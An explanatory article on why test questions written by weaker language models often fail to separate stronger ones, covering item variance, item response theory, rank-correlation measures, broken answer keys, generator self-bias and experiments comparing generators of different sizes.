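# Why test questions written by weaker AI models often fail to separate strong ones, and what this does to rankings

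## Test items, score spread and rankings

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly by giving them the same test and counting correct answers. People wrote the questions for older tests, but language models now write a growing share because they can produce thousands quickly and cheaply. A test written this way can still fail to separate better models from worse ones, which is its main purpose. If every model in a strong group answers a question correctly, that question gives no evidence about which model is better, and a ranking based mostly on such questions is largely due to chance. The tools for analysing this problem come from psychometrics, the statistics of exams and mental tests, where the same problem arises when an exam is too easy for the class.

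In a small example of the problem, four models, A to D, answer five questions. Each correct answer is marked 1 and each wrong answer 0.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All four models pass items 1 and 2. Removing those items lowers every total by two points, from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the order and the point gaps stay the same. Adding easy questions doesn't change them either. With fifty more that everyone passes, A would score 55 out of 55 and D 52 out of 55, or 100% against 95%. A reader of the percentages might think the models nearly equal, but the evidence for placing A above D would still be the same three questions.

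### How a synthetic test works

An item is one test question together with its answer key or scoring rule. In a synthetic test, a language model called the generator writes the items. The models being compared, called the pool, answer them, and a program or another language model marks the answers. The marks form a grid like the one above, with a row for each model and a column for each item, and the row totals give the ranking. If the generator is also in the pool, it may do better on its own items than its ability warrants, an advantage known as self-bias.

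Researchers check the ranking by comparing it with a reference ranking that they have some reason to trust. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) took their reference from two public leaderboards on which people judge the models' answers. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared each benchmark (a published standard test) with other benchmarks on the same subject. Both kinds of reference can be wrong, because voters may reward style and benchmarks on the same subject may share faults. Poor agreement can therefore come from problems with the reference or with the ranking being checked.

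### Pass rate and item variance

The pass rate of an item, p, is the share of the pool that answers it correctly. The variance of a right-or-wrong item is p(1 − p), which measures how much the pool differs on it. Variance is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0, so a question that everybody or nobody answers correctly is useless for ranking.

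An item separates two models when one passes it and the other fails. A pool of 20 models has 190 pairs, and an item that ten models pass separates 10 × 10 = 100 of them. An item that 19 models pass separates only 19 pairs, all of which include the one model that failed. In a pool of n models, an item that a fraction p of them pass separates n²p(1 − p) pairs, so the item's variance, p(1 − p), is the number of separated pairs divided by n².

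Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that for safety tests, where a pass is a safe response, only the items on which models disagree carry a meaningful ranking signal. Before choosing smaller sets of items, they removed every item with a variance of 0.01 or less. Their benchmarks had between 29 and 82 models each, and with that many models, a single dissenting one is enough to raise an item's variance above 0.01, so the rule removes only items on which all the models agree. Many of the remaining items may still separate very few pairs of models. The same paper cites earlier work on ability tests in which fewer than 10% of the items determined most of the leaderboard.

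### Score spread

Item variance belongs to one question. A ranking depends on the totals, and the variance of the models' total scores across the pool is the score spread. The two are connected by an identity:

variance of totals = sum of the item variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between items

The covariance of two items is positive when models that pass one tend to pass the other, and negative when they tend to fail it. In the miniature test, the item variances are 0, 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.625. Twice the sum of the covariances is also 0.625. Together these make 1.25, which is the variance of the totals 5, 4, 3 and 2.

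High variance on each item doesn't guarantee that total scores will vary. Suppose a test has two items, and models A and B pass only the first, while C and D pass only the second. Each item has the maximum variance of 0.25, but their covariance is −0.25, so the variance of the total scores is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0. All four models score one point.

In a long test, covariances between items contribute most of the variance in total scores because there are so many of them. A test of 100 items has 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. If every item has a pass rate of 0.5 and every pair of items correlates at 0.1, the totals have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16.5 questions. If every pass rate rises to 0.95 and the correlations stay the same, the standard deviation falls to about 7.2. An item with no variance also has zero covariance with every other item,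 so it adds nothing to the score spread. When nearly every model passes most of the items, the score spread shrinks towards or below the level of measurement noise, which is called variance collapse.

### Discrimination and broken items

Discrimination is how strongly success on an item goes with ability. Ability can't be observed directly, so a common measure is the item-rest correlation, which is the correlation, across the pool, between passing the item and the score on all the other items. The item itself is left out because an item correlates with the full total partly by being included in it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) writes out the covariance between an item and the full total as the sum of the item's covariances with the other items plus its own variance. For item 4 of the miniature test, the correlation is 0.89 with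 the full total and 0.71 with the score on the other items. In a test of a thousand items, the difference is negligible. The correlation is undefined for items 1 and 2 because its formula divides by a standard deviation of zero.

If a sixth item with a wrong answer key is added, A and B lose the point because they give the true answer, while C and D gain it by making the mistake that the key lists as correct. The pass rate is 0.5 and the item variance is 0.25, the maximum. But the totals are now 5, 4, 4 and 3, so B and C are tied, and the score spread has dropped from 1.25 to 0.5. A second item with the same fault would bring C level with A. An item needs variance to separate models, but variance is not sufficient, because a faulty item can separate them in the wrong order. The fault shows up in the item-rest correlation, which is −0.89 for the sixth item.

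A broken item is ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly keyed. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) also count items that are graded faultily or test a skill other than the intended one. They note that one or two poor items can decide the order among the best models. About 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before a revision and second from the top afterwards. Rankings on GSM8K were especially vulnerable to broken items because, of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined, it left the top model the least room to improve. When strong models pass nearly all the sound items, the broken ones supply much of the remaining variance in scores.

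Other data also show that items can spread models' scores widely without ranking the models correctly. *MetaEval*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, used the answers of 213 models to sort the items of five benchmarks into five groups by a related measure of discrimination. Rankings from the most discriminating group had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on the whole benchmark, partly because the whole benchmark includes that group. The least discriminating items could produce a ranking that was negatively correlated with the overall one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, those items still spread the models' scores unusually widely, which *MetaEval* attributes to chance or to quirks of the questions that let weaker models outscore stronger ones.

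Qian and colleagues counted such reversals as cases in which a larger model fails an item that a smaller model of the same family passes. In their group of five knowledge and instruction-following benchmarks, the ones that separated the models more always did worse on reversals. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. An item that every model passes cannot produce a reversal, so an easy test can do well on this measure even if it doesn't separate the models.

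An item with a negative item-rest correlation may be flawed, but a person has to check it. If a test measures two unrelated skills, a sound item on one of them can correlate negatively with the rest. Truong and colleagues had experts inspect the items that such statistics had flagged on nine benchmarks, and at best 84% were flawed.

### The item response model

Pass rates and item-rest correlations depend on who takes the test. An item may have p = 0.5 in a pool of small models and p = 1 in a pool of large ones. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that most of this literature borrows from, tries to describe the item apart from the pool. Its two-parameter model gives the probability P that a particular model passes a particular item:

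P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the model taking the test. The difficulty b, on the same scale, is the ability at which the chance of passing is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of passing, P, rises with ability. *A visual guide to item response theory* (Partchev, 2004) shows that the slope of this curve is a/4 where θ equals b. If a is large, models just below b mostly fail and models just above it mostly pass, whereas if a is small, the chance of passing rises slowly over a wide range of ability.

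The information that an item gives about a model of ability θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information peaks at a²/4, where θ = b and P = 0.5. Comparing two models of nearly equal ability, at θ = 1 and θ = 1.5, on items with a = 1 shows why. On an item of difficulty 1.25, they have a 44% and a 56% chance of passing. On an item of difficulty −2, the chances are 95% and 97%, so the same difference in ability hardly ever shows in their answers. Halfway between the two models' abilities, the harder item has an information of 0.25 and the easy one 0.036, so about seven easy items provide as much information as one harder item. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the sum.

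Steep items give more information only about models near their difficulty, even though a enters as a square. Raising the easy item's a from 1 to 3 cuts its information about a model at 1.25 from 0.036 to about 0.0005, because nearly every model of that strength then passes. Zhou and colleagues found this effect in real results from 12 models, including several weak ones they had added on purpose. They picked the 400 items with the highest discrimination out of 41,871. Across all 12 models, the score variance was 0.1841 on these items (with scores running from 0 to 1) and 0.0434 on all items together. Without the weak models, the variance on the selected items was 0.0000 to four decimal places, so the items separated weak models from strong ones but barely separated the strong ones from each other.

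Which items are useful therefore depends on the ability of the models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that improves steadily during training and tracked how informative each item was in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations. Very easy items were the most informative at the start of training, and very hard ones were at the end. They also found that many items with low discrimination (a) were mislabelled, which fits the behaviour of the wrongly keyed item above.

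In these formulas, P is one model's chance of passing one item, while the pass rate p is the share of the pool that passes it. Truong and colleagues split an item's variance across the pool into the average of P(1 − P) over the models, which is luck, and the variance of P between the models, which is real difference. If every model in the pool is guessing at even odds, item variance is about 0.25 and all of it is luck. If half the pool is certain to pass and half is certain to fail, item variance is also 0.25, but all of it is real difference.

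### Measures of agreement between rankings

Suppose a reference test exists for the four models of the miniature test, and it places C slightly above B.

| Model | Synthetic test (out of 5) | Reference test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80 |
| B | 4 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 62 |
| D | 2 | 40 |

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. It is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations, and here it is 0.93. It depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so if C had scored 78% on the reference test, the correlation would drop to 0.71 even though the order would be the same.

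Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here the two ranks differ by one for B and for C, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's τ (tau) is the number of pairs that two tests order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models form six pairs, and the two tests order five of them alike and one differently, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs ordered alike, here 5/6 or 83%. When there are no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. A pairwise accuracy of 50% is therefore a τ of zero, which means the tests order as many pairs differently as alike.

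How ties are scored matters, because a test with little score spread produces many of them. If B and C had tied on the synthetic test, the simplest form of τ would be 5/6, or 0.83, which is higher than the 0.67 for ranking them in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy would be 83% or 92%, depending on whether a tie counts as zero or half a point. ρ, τ and pairwise accuracy also give no extra weight to the top of the ranking, so swapping the top two models lowers them exactly as much as swapping the bottom two, although most leaderboard readers care far more about the top.

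All these measures also depend on how varied the pool is. A correlation falls when the models compared are close in ability, an effect called range restriction. On the full set of items, Zhou and colleagues found a τ of 0.64 with the human-judged ranking when the pool included weak models and 0.24 when it didn't. Pairs of one weak and one strong model are easy to order correctly, and removing them leaves the hard pairs. The narrow range was only part of the problem, because τ among the strong models alone rose to 0.90 when the researchers used 1,000 items chosen for their information. With eight strong models at most, a single swapped pair moves τ by 0.07 or more, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but a rise from 0.24 to 0.90 requires many pairs to change order.

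## Why a generator writes questions that strong models all answer

A short argument explains why a test written by a weaker model tends to be too easy for stronger ones:

1. A usable item needs a correct answer key.
2. A generator that works from its own knowledge can supply a reliable key only for questions that it can answer.
3. Models stronger than the generator can answer most of those questions too.
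4. The valid items therefore cluster where the pass rate of a strong pool is close to 1 and item variance is close to zero.

The two-parameter item response model shows how large the effect could be. If the generator has a 90% chance of answering items with a discrimination of 1, a model one unit of ability above it passes them 96% of the time, and a model two units above passes them 98.5% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of both models, the average pass rate is about 97% and the item variance is about 0.026, roughly a tenth of the maximum. Items that the generator gets right only half the time would separate the two models much better. The models would pass those 73% and 88% of the time, and the variance would be about 0.16. How well the items separate strong models therefore depends heavily on how often the generator must be able to answer a question before its answer key is reliable.

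The wrongly keyed item in the miniature test showed why right-or-wrong questions need a correct key. For tasks with no single right answer, a scoring rule replaces the key. In translation, for example, a program can grade a model's output against the original text, without a reference translation. The generator then only has to write the original text, which could in principle be one it can't translate itself. But the scoring program now has to judge the translations reliably, instead of the generator having to supply a correct answer.

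### Keys at the edge of the generator's ability

A generator can answer its own question ten times and use the most common answer as the key. If the right answer comes up four times and the six wrong ones are all different, the key is correct even though the model usually gets the question wrong. But if five of the six wrong attempts make the same tempting mistake, that mistake becomes the key.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured what happens to such keys when a model learns to write harder mathematics questions. They started with two copies of the same small model. The Challenger wrote questions, and the Solver answered each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer became the key. Training rewarded the Challenger with 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the share of the ten answers that agreed with the key, so the reward was highest when exactly half agreed. The Solver then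 trained on the new questions, and the cycle repeated. After each of three rounds, the researchers sampled 200 questions and treated the answers of GPT-4o, a much larger model, as correct.

| Questions from | Score of the first-round Solver | Keys that match GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47% | 63% |

The questions became harder for a fixed model while the keys became less accurate. GPT-4o must have made some of the mistakes itself, but agreement also fell with Gemini as the marker, from 71% to 42% over four rounds. Keys were even less accurate when a single model both wrote and solved the questions, with 63% right after one round and 33% after three. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since the writer and the solver then share the same biases. Ordinary synthetic tests may have the same problem, because one model usually writes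 both the question and the key. *VisPlay* (2025), which applies a similar method to questions about images, also reports that the estimated accuracy of the keys fell from 72% to 61%.

The reward in *R-Zero* can't distinguish a hard question from a broken one. If a question is ambiguous, attempts that read it differently can give different answers, and the question then earns the same reward as a sound one at the limit of the Solver's ability. Wrong keys also make the test look harder than it is. If GPT-4o's answers are right, a model that answered every question from the third round correctly would score only 63% against those keys. A weak generator pushed to write hard questions is likely to produce many such items. Their scores vary a lot, but wrongly keyed items usually discriminate poorly between strong and weak models.

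Harder questions don't always come with worse keys, however. *D²Evo* (2026) trains a question writer that starts from existing questions near the limit of the solver's ability. As its questions became harder, a larger share of their keys matched GPT-5.2's answers. The same final version of the solver voted on the keys for every round, so the improvement must have come from the questions. This suggests part of the decline in *R-Zero* was due to badly posed questions, which a better writer can avoid.

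In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at which questions come out valid, by giving 16 models an answer and asking for a question that has it. When the answer was a whole number, the models were far worse at this than at answering questions, by more than 80 percentage points in some cases. In a sample the researchers read of questions that three strong models had written for such numbers, the invalid ones often needed several steps, such as adding up a series of primes, while the valid ones were mostly a single operation or a plain fact, such as the number of days in a leap year. When the answer was a number tied to a fact, such as a date, the models failed more often on numbers that appear rarely in a large collection of training text. Throwing out the invalid questions would therefore leave simpler questions about more common facts, which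 is the clustering expected from the argument. Newer models are much better at arithmetic than these 2024 models, but the same selection should occur at whatever point a generator reaches its own limit.

The same experiment shows that a generator can give a wrong key to a question it can answer. GPT-4 was asked to write a question whose answer is 488, and it asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. It then answered its own question correctly, with 77. Claude Opus correctly answered 33% of its own invalid questions. Having the generator answer these questions without seeing the key would expose the error.

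### Whether stronger models can answer the same questions

The calculation at the start of this section placed all models on one scale of ability, which assumes that a stronger model is better at everything. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this assumption. The researchers trained one model both to write questions and to answer them. When later versions of the model answered an early version's questions, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. But those later versions had practised on this kind of question, and they descended from the model that wrote the questions. Models from different companies may have less in common.

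Translation offers a better test. In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes. Each model then translated all the texts into English. The researchers chose languages with little training text because, in major languages, the best models often rate each other's translations as nearly perfect and the differences disappear.

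They ranked the three models from 1 to 3 on every text and defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative number means the model does better on its own test. When an independent program graded the translations, self-bias averaged −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the figures were −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55. So even with a neutral grader, a generator's texts were slightly harder for its rivals than for the generator itself. An advantage of a tenth to a quarter of a rank is modest, but it can decide the order of models that are otherwise close.

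Part of the advantage may come from a lack of variety in each model's texts. In Bemba and Aymara, a model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts, and their vocabulary was less varied than that of human writers. Xu and colleagues compared each generator's 50 most similar texts with its 50 least similar. Gemini's self-bias was −0.40 on the most similar texts and −0.25 on the least similar, and Claude's was −0.69 and −0.60. GPT-4.1's hardly changed, at −0.28 and −0.27, so a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. In the opposite direction, when the models translated English texts into Bemba and Aymara, self-bias was under 0.15 in magnitude in every case and sometimes had the opposite sign.

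The tests separated weaker models better. On Bemba, the tests from all three generators ranked the same three open models in the same order: Gemma 3 first (average rank 1.1 to 1.2), Mistral Large second (1.6 to 1.7) and Qwen3 third (2.3 to 2.6). This fits the argument that only models at or above the generator's level should score about the same.

### Writing the question and the answer together

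Xu and colleagues also tested whether a generator writes an easier item when it has to write the answer at the same time. Each model wrote only the source text in one condition, and the text with an English translation in the other. A program called MetricX then graded translations of these texts by comparing them with the source. It never used the generator's translation, so any difference in scores between the conditions has to come from the source texts. Scores nearer to zero mean fewer errors.

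| Language and condition | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba, text only | −8.49 | −5.33 | −4.07 |
| Bemba, text and translation | −2.73 | −4.76 | −3.89 |
| Aymara, text only | −12.90 | −10.40 | −8.29 |
| Aymara, text and translation | −7.54 | −9.60 | −8.13 |

All six scores improved when the model also wrote a translation. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that must supply a translation avoids sentences it isn't confident of translating. If they are right, requiring an answer key makes questions easier as the model writes them, before anyone filters out the bad ones.

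But the improvement varies widely, from more than five points for Gemini in both languages to less than one point for GPT-4.1 and less than 0.2 for Claude. The models come in the same order for how often they got stuck in a loop, repeating the same four words ten times or more. When they wrote only the source text, this happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A text that is mostly one repeated word is bound to get a poor translation score. If writing a translation alongside keeps a model out of such loops, Gemini's large gain would come mostly from having fewer broken texts, not from choosing easier sentences. Claude had no loops to avoid, and its gain is so small that it could be chance. The experiment is consistent with the idea that co-written answers make items easier, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from Gemini's figures alone.

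Self-bias also persisted when the models wrote only source texts. When each generator graded its own test, self-bias ranged from −0.25 to −0.76 across the two languages, about as strong as when the models wrote translations too. Asking a generator for questions without answers therefore wouldn't remove its advantage.

### Easy questions well inside the limit

The argument implies a limit on how hard a question with an answer key can be. Generators often write questions far below that limit, for reasons that have little to do with what they can answer.

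One reason is that some generators write long questions, and the extra detail can give a model more ways to reach the answer. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions from short passages and compared the results with human questions on the same passages. The models under test didn't see the passage, so each question had to identify its subject by itself. "What day was the game played on?" can't be answered without the article about Super Bowl 50 that it refers to. The generators added detail to avoid this problem, and some added a great deal. One question asked for the year in which French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg on Cape Breton Island and secured the sea approaches to Quebec. A model that doesn't connect the fortress with a date may still connect the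 naval campaign or the defence of Quebec with one. The longer a generator's questions were, the further models' scores on them tended to rise above their scores on the human questions. The trend is rough, and GPT-4.1 mini, whose questions nearly every model answered, lies well above it, so length probably isn't the only cause.

Another reason is that generators write repetitive questions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "information symmetry": when the writer and the solver draw on the same knowledge, the writer can't ask about anything the solver doesn't know, and the questions become simpler and more alike. Majurski and Matuszek tried to prevent repetition by having the generator list the topics in each passage before writing, so that it wouldn't keep asking about the most obvious one. Even so, questions by GPT-4.1, one of the stronger generators, were less varied than most, although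 they were clear and had correct answer keys. Ten questions about the same well-known fact provide little more evidence than one, and every strong model is likely to have learned that fact.

Generators are also poor judges of difficulty, so telling them to write hard questions may have little effect. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to write 385 new "hard" programming problems, modelled on 21 real ones from the practice site LeetCode. They then removed any comments about difficulty and had GPT-4o label the problems again. It called 384 of them medium and one hard. Nobody checked how many programmers or models could solve the problems, and GPT-4o's labels for real problems were unreliable. Of 385 problems that LeetCode rates as hard, it called 321 easy, 43 medium and 21 hard. If all its labels were right, GPT-4o's problems would be harder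 than LeetCode's hardest category, which is unlikely. The researchers had also removed numerical information such as the limits on input size, which often determines whether a programming problem is hard. The results suggest that GPT-4o had no stable standard of difficulty to aim for when it worked from the text alone.

For ranking, it matters more whether a generator can recognise an item that separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, tested this with school mathematics. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of about 2,500 problems from 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students, then showed pairs of problems to four open-weight models. The models picked the harder problem 64% to 69% of the time, clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, but they picked the more discriminating one only 31% to 47% of the time.

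A score that far below chance means that the models were following a rule that favored the less discriminating problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest scorer, would have been right 69% of the time if all its answers had been reversed, and it did worse on pairs with a large difference in discrimination than on pairs with a small one. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models chose the harder problem, although scores on a problem that nearly everyone fails vary little. The prompt didn't define "more discriminating", so some of the failure may be a misunderstanding of the term. The test takers were also children, and an item that separates children needn't separate language models. But a generator that equates discrimination with difficulty would respond to a request for discriminating items by writing the hardest questions it could, and those have the least reliable answer keys.

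The same models had trouble predicting which wrong answers students would choose. On multiple-choice problems, the best of them identified the most commonly chosen wrong option 48% of the time, against 36% by chance. Three of the four did worse than chance at identifying the least commonly chosen one. A wrong option that nobody would choose adds nothing to a question. If two of the three wrong options are implausible, a model that is unsure of the answer has an even chance of guessing it.

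### Keys for questions that the generator can't answer

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a generator can key only questions it can answer. Verifying an answer is often much easier than finding it, and a generator can key questions beyond its own ability if it has something when writing them that the test takers lack. For example, multiplying the primes 1,009 and 1,013 to get 1,022,117 takes a moment, but finding the two factors from the product by hand takes far longer. A writer who starts with the factors can ask for them and be certain of the key without having solved the problem.

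In *SPICE*, a model wrote questions from a document, took the answers from the text, and then had to answer without the document. Early in training, given a passage on the scale of the solar system, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, given the same passage, it described a distant planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses and asked how far away the star was. The answer was the distance from Earth to the Sun, which was also in the passage, but a solver had to work out the proportions to reach it. The version of the model in the first comparison passed only 55% of the questions it had written itself, and only 35% of those written at the end of training.

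Some of those failures may be due to faulty keys, because Liu and colleagues automatically rejected questions only for bad formatting. The keys for the earlier questions can't have been very bad, since later versions of the model agreed with 85% of them. Majurski and Matuszek had GPT-OSS-120B write questions from textbooks and checked 120 of them by hand, finding that 111 were well formed and had a correct key. One of the nine faulty questions asked what "the text" said about corrosion on the Statue of Liberty, although test takers never see the text. An error rate of 7.5% is low for a machine-written test but still a problem on an easy one. If strong models fail 3% of the 111 sound questions, each loses three or four points on them, while its score on the nine faulty questions may depend on luck.

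Majurski and Matuszek also show that giving the generator a document makes harder questions possible but doesn't guarantee them. Models scored nearly the same on GPT-4.1 mini's test, even though its questions were based on documents. If the generator only rephrases a sentence about a famous event, other models can answer from memory.

Search works in a similar way, except that the generator has to find its documents. It can follow links from page to page, collect a fact from each, and ask a question that requires the whole chain. The generator has the answer because it has already followed the links, while the test taker has to discover which links to follow. *π-Play* (2026) trains a question writer for models that use search, and one fixed solver's score fell from 57.1 on the writer's earlier questions to 45.1 on later ones. The later questions could have been harder, but more of them could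 also have been broken. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) comes closer to ruling out broken questions. Its question writer builds each question along a path in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. The questions became harder during training while the share of valid ones rose, whereas the answer keys in *R-Zero* became less reliable.

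A model can use computation to answer a question it couldn't answer from knowledge. Suppose the question is how many ways ten guests can sit in a row if certain pairs can't sit together. A model that can't derive the answer can still write a short program that tries all 3,628,800 arrangements and counts the acceptable ones. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for programming contests. A model writes a new problem with two solutions, a fast one and a slow one that works by brute force. The system keeps the problem only if both programs give the same output on every test case. Of the problems that passed this check, 94% were correct. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies a system called Absolute Zero, in which the model proposes a program and an input, and the question is what the program will output. Running the program provides the answer.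 The questions became harder as training went on, but the answer keys didn't depend on the model's ability to answer them.

If a generator changes one line of a correct proof or program to introduce an error, it can ask where the mistake is and already know the answer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues planted such errors to test their own judging programs. They had a model make small faulty changes to a correct solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and kept the judging program that accepted the original and rejected the largest number of altered versions. Test questions made this way can still be flawed, because the original may contain another mistake or the change may be harmless.

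Building a problem backwards from its answer is reliable only if a dependable step leads from the answer to the question. Multiplication is such a step, so the answer key to the factoring question is certain. GPT-4 had no such calculation when it had to write a question for the answer 488, so it produced one that might fit. Balepur and colleagues found that models did better with names and other text answers, where they were slightly more accurate at writing a question than at answering one. Many true statements about Vincent van Gogh can be turned into a question with that answer, but a calculation with several steps has to come out at exactly 488.

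A generator is therefore limited by what it can verify with the documents and tools it has. The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in 2001, in a line that *AutoCode* quotes, that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. When a generator writes a question from memory, it can usually check the answer only by answering the question again, so it can verify little more than it can answer, and the original argument holds. A document or a program can let it verify answers to much harder questions than it could answer unaided, so a fairly weak generator can write sound questions that much stronger models fail. These checks still miss some faults. For example, running a program confirms the result of a calculation, but not that the question's wording describes the same calculation.

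## What experiments show about generator strength

Experiments only partly support the idea that a generator's weakness makes its questions too easy. If it does, tests should improve as generators get stronger. Researchers can check this by having several generators write tests from the same material, giving every test to the same pool of models, and comparing each resulting ranking with a reference ranking. Very small generators often write poor tests, but the clearest case of variance collapse came from a fairly capable model, and several strong models wrote worse tests than weaker ones did.

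### A test that nearly every model passed

Majurski and Matuszek compared the most generators, 13 models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of a model's size), to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Each model wrote questions from 100 passages in each of 12 datasets, then answered the questions written by all 13. Human-written questions on the same passages served as the reference.

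The table below shows how closely each synthetic test agrees with the human one. The Pearson columns compare every model's score on every dataset, and the Spearman columns compare the order of the models' average scores.

| Generator | Multiple choice, Pearson | Multiple choice, Spearman | Open-ended, Pearson | Open-ended, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
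| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
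| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

All the models scored close to 100% on GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice test, so their scores on it correlated only weakly with their scores on the human questions (Pearson 0.276). The rankings agreed more closely (Spearman 0.753). Each model's average covers all 12 datasets, and with that many questions even small differences can put models in roughly the right order. The root-mean-square difference between a model's rank on this test and its rank on the human questions was 2.6 places, compared with 1.5 for Llama 4 Maverick's test, which had the highest Spearman correlation (0.923). A random order would give about 5.3.

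With only 13 models, these correlations are rough. On a smaller selection of the datasets, GPT-4.1 mini's Spearman correlation was 0.56, the lowest of the 12 generators in that comparison. Llama 4 Maverick's lead is also less certain than it looks, because Maverick had reworded the human questions to make sense without the passage and written wrong options for most of them. When Gemma 3 27B prepared the human questions instead, on the smaller selection, Gemma's own test had a correlation of 0.99 and Maverick's had 0.95. But Maverick's test did best again when o4-mini did the rewording, so it was probably a good test in its own right.

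Majurski and Matuszek suspect that GPT-4.1 mini's questions were easy because they were long. One, from a passage about antibiotics, asked how overuse, particularly in livestock, speeds up bacterial resistance and what this means for global health. The wording reveals that overuse causes resistance, which rules out two wrong options: that easy access to antibiotics prevents resistance, and that their use in livestock has no significant effect. The last wrong option is about limited use, not overuse, so a model could find the right answer without knowing anything about bacteria. Llama 4 Maverick's question on the same topic had 22 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 37, and asked only for the main mechanism. Its wrong options included the spread of resistant bacteria through food, which a model might well choose.

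Weak wrong answers in multiple-choice questions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini's open-ended test had no answer options and its Pearson correlation was just as low. Long questions also raised the scores of smaller models, which narrows the gap between the bottom and top of the pool. The problem isn't limited to weak generators, since Majurski and Matuszek also describe questions by the stronger models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as long and overly easy.

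### Generators with 3 to 8 billion parameters

Three of the four generators with between 3 and 8 billion parameters produced worse multiple-choice rankings than GPT-4.1 mini did. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, second only to Llama 4 Maverick. The correlation averaged 0.53 for the four small generators and 0.80 for the other nine. In the Gemma family, it rose with model size, from 0.55 to 0.74 to 0.88. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 0.25 at 3 billion parameters to 0.89 at 8 billion, and was about the same at 70 billion.

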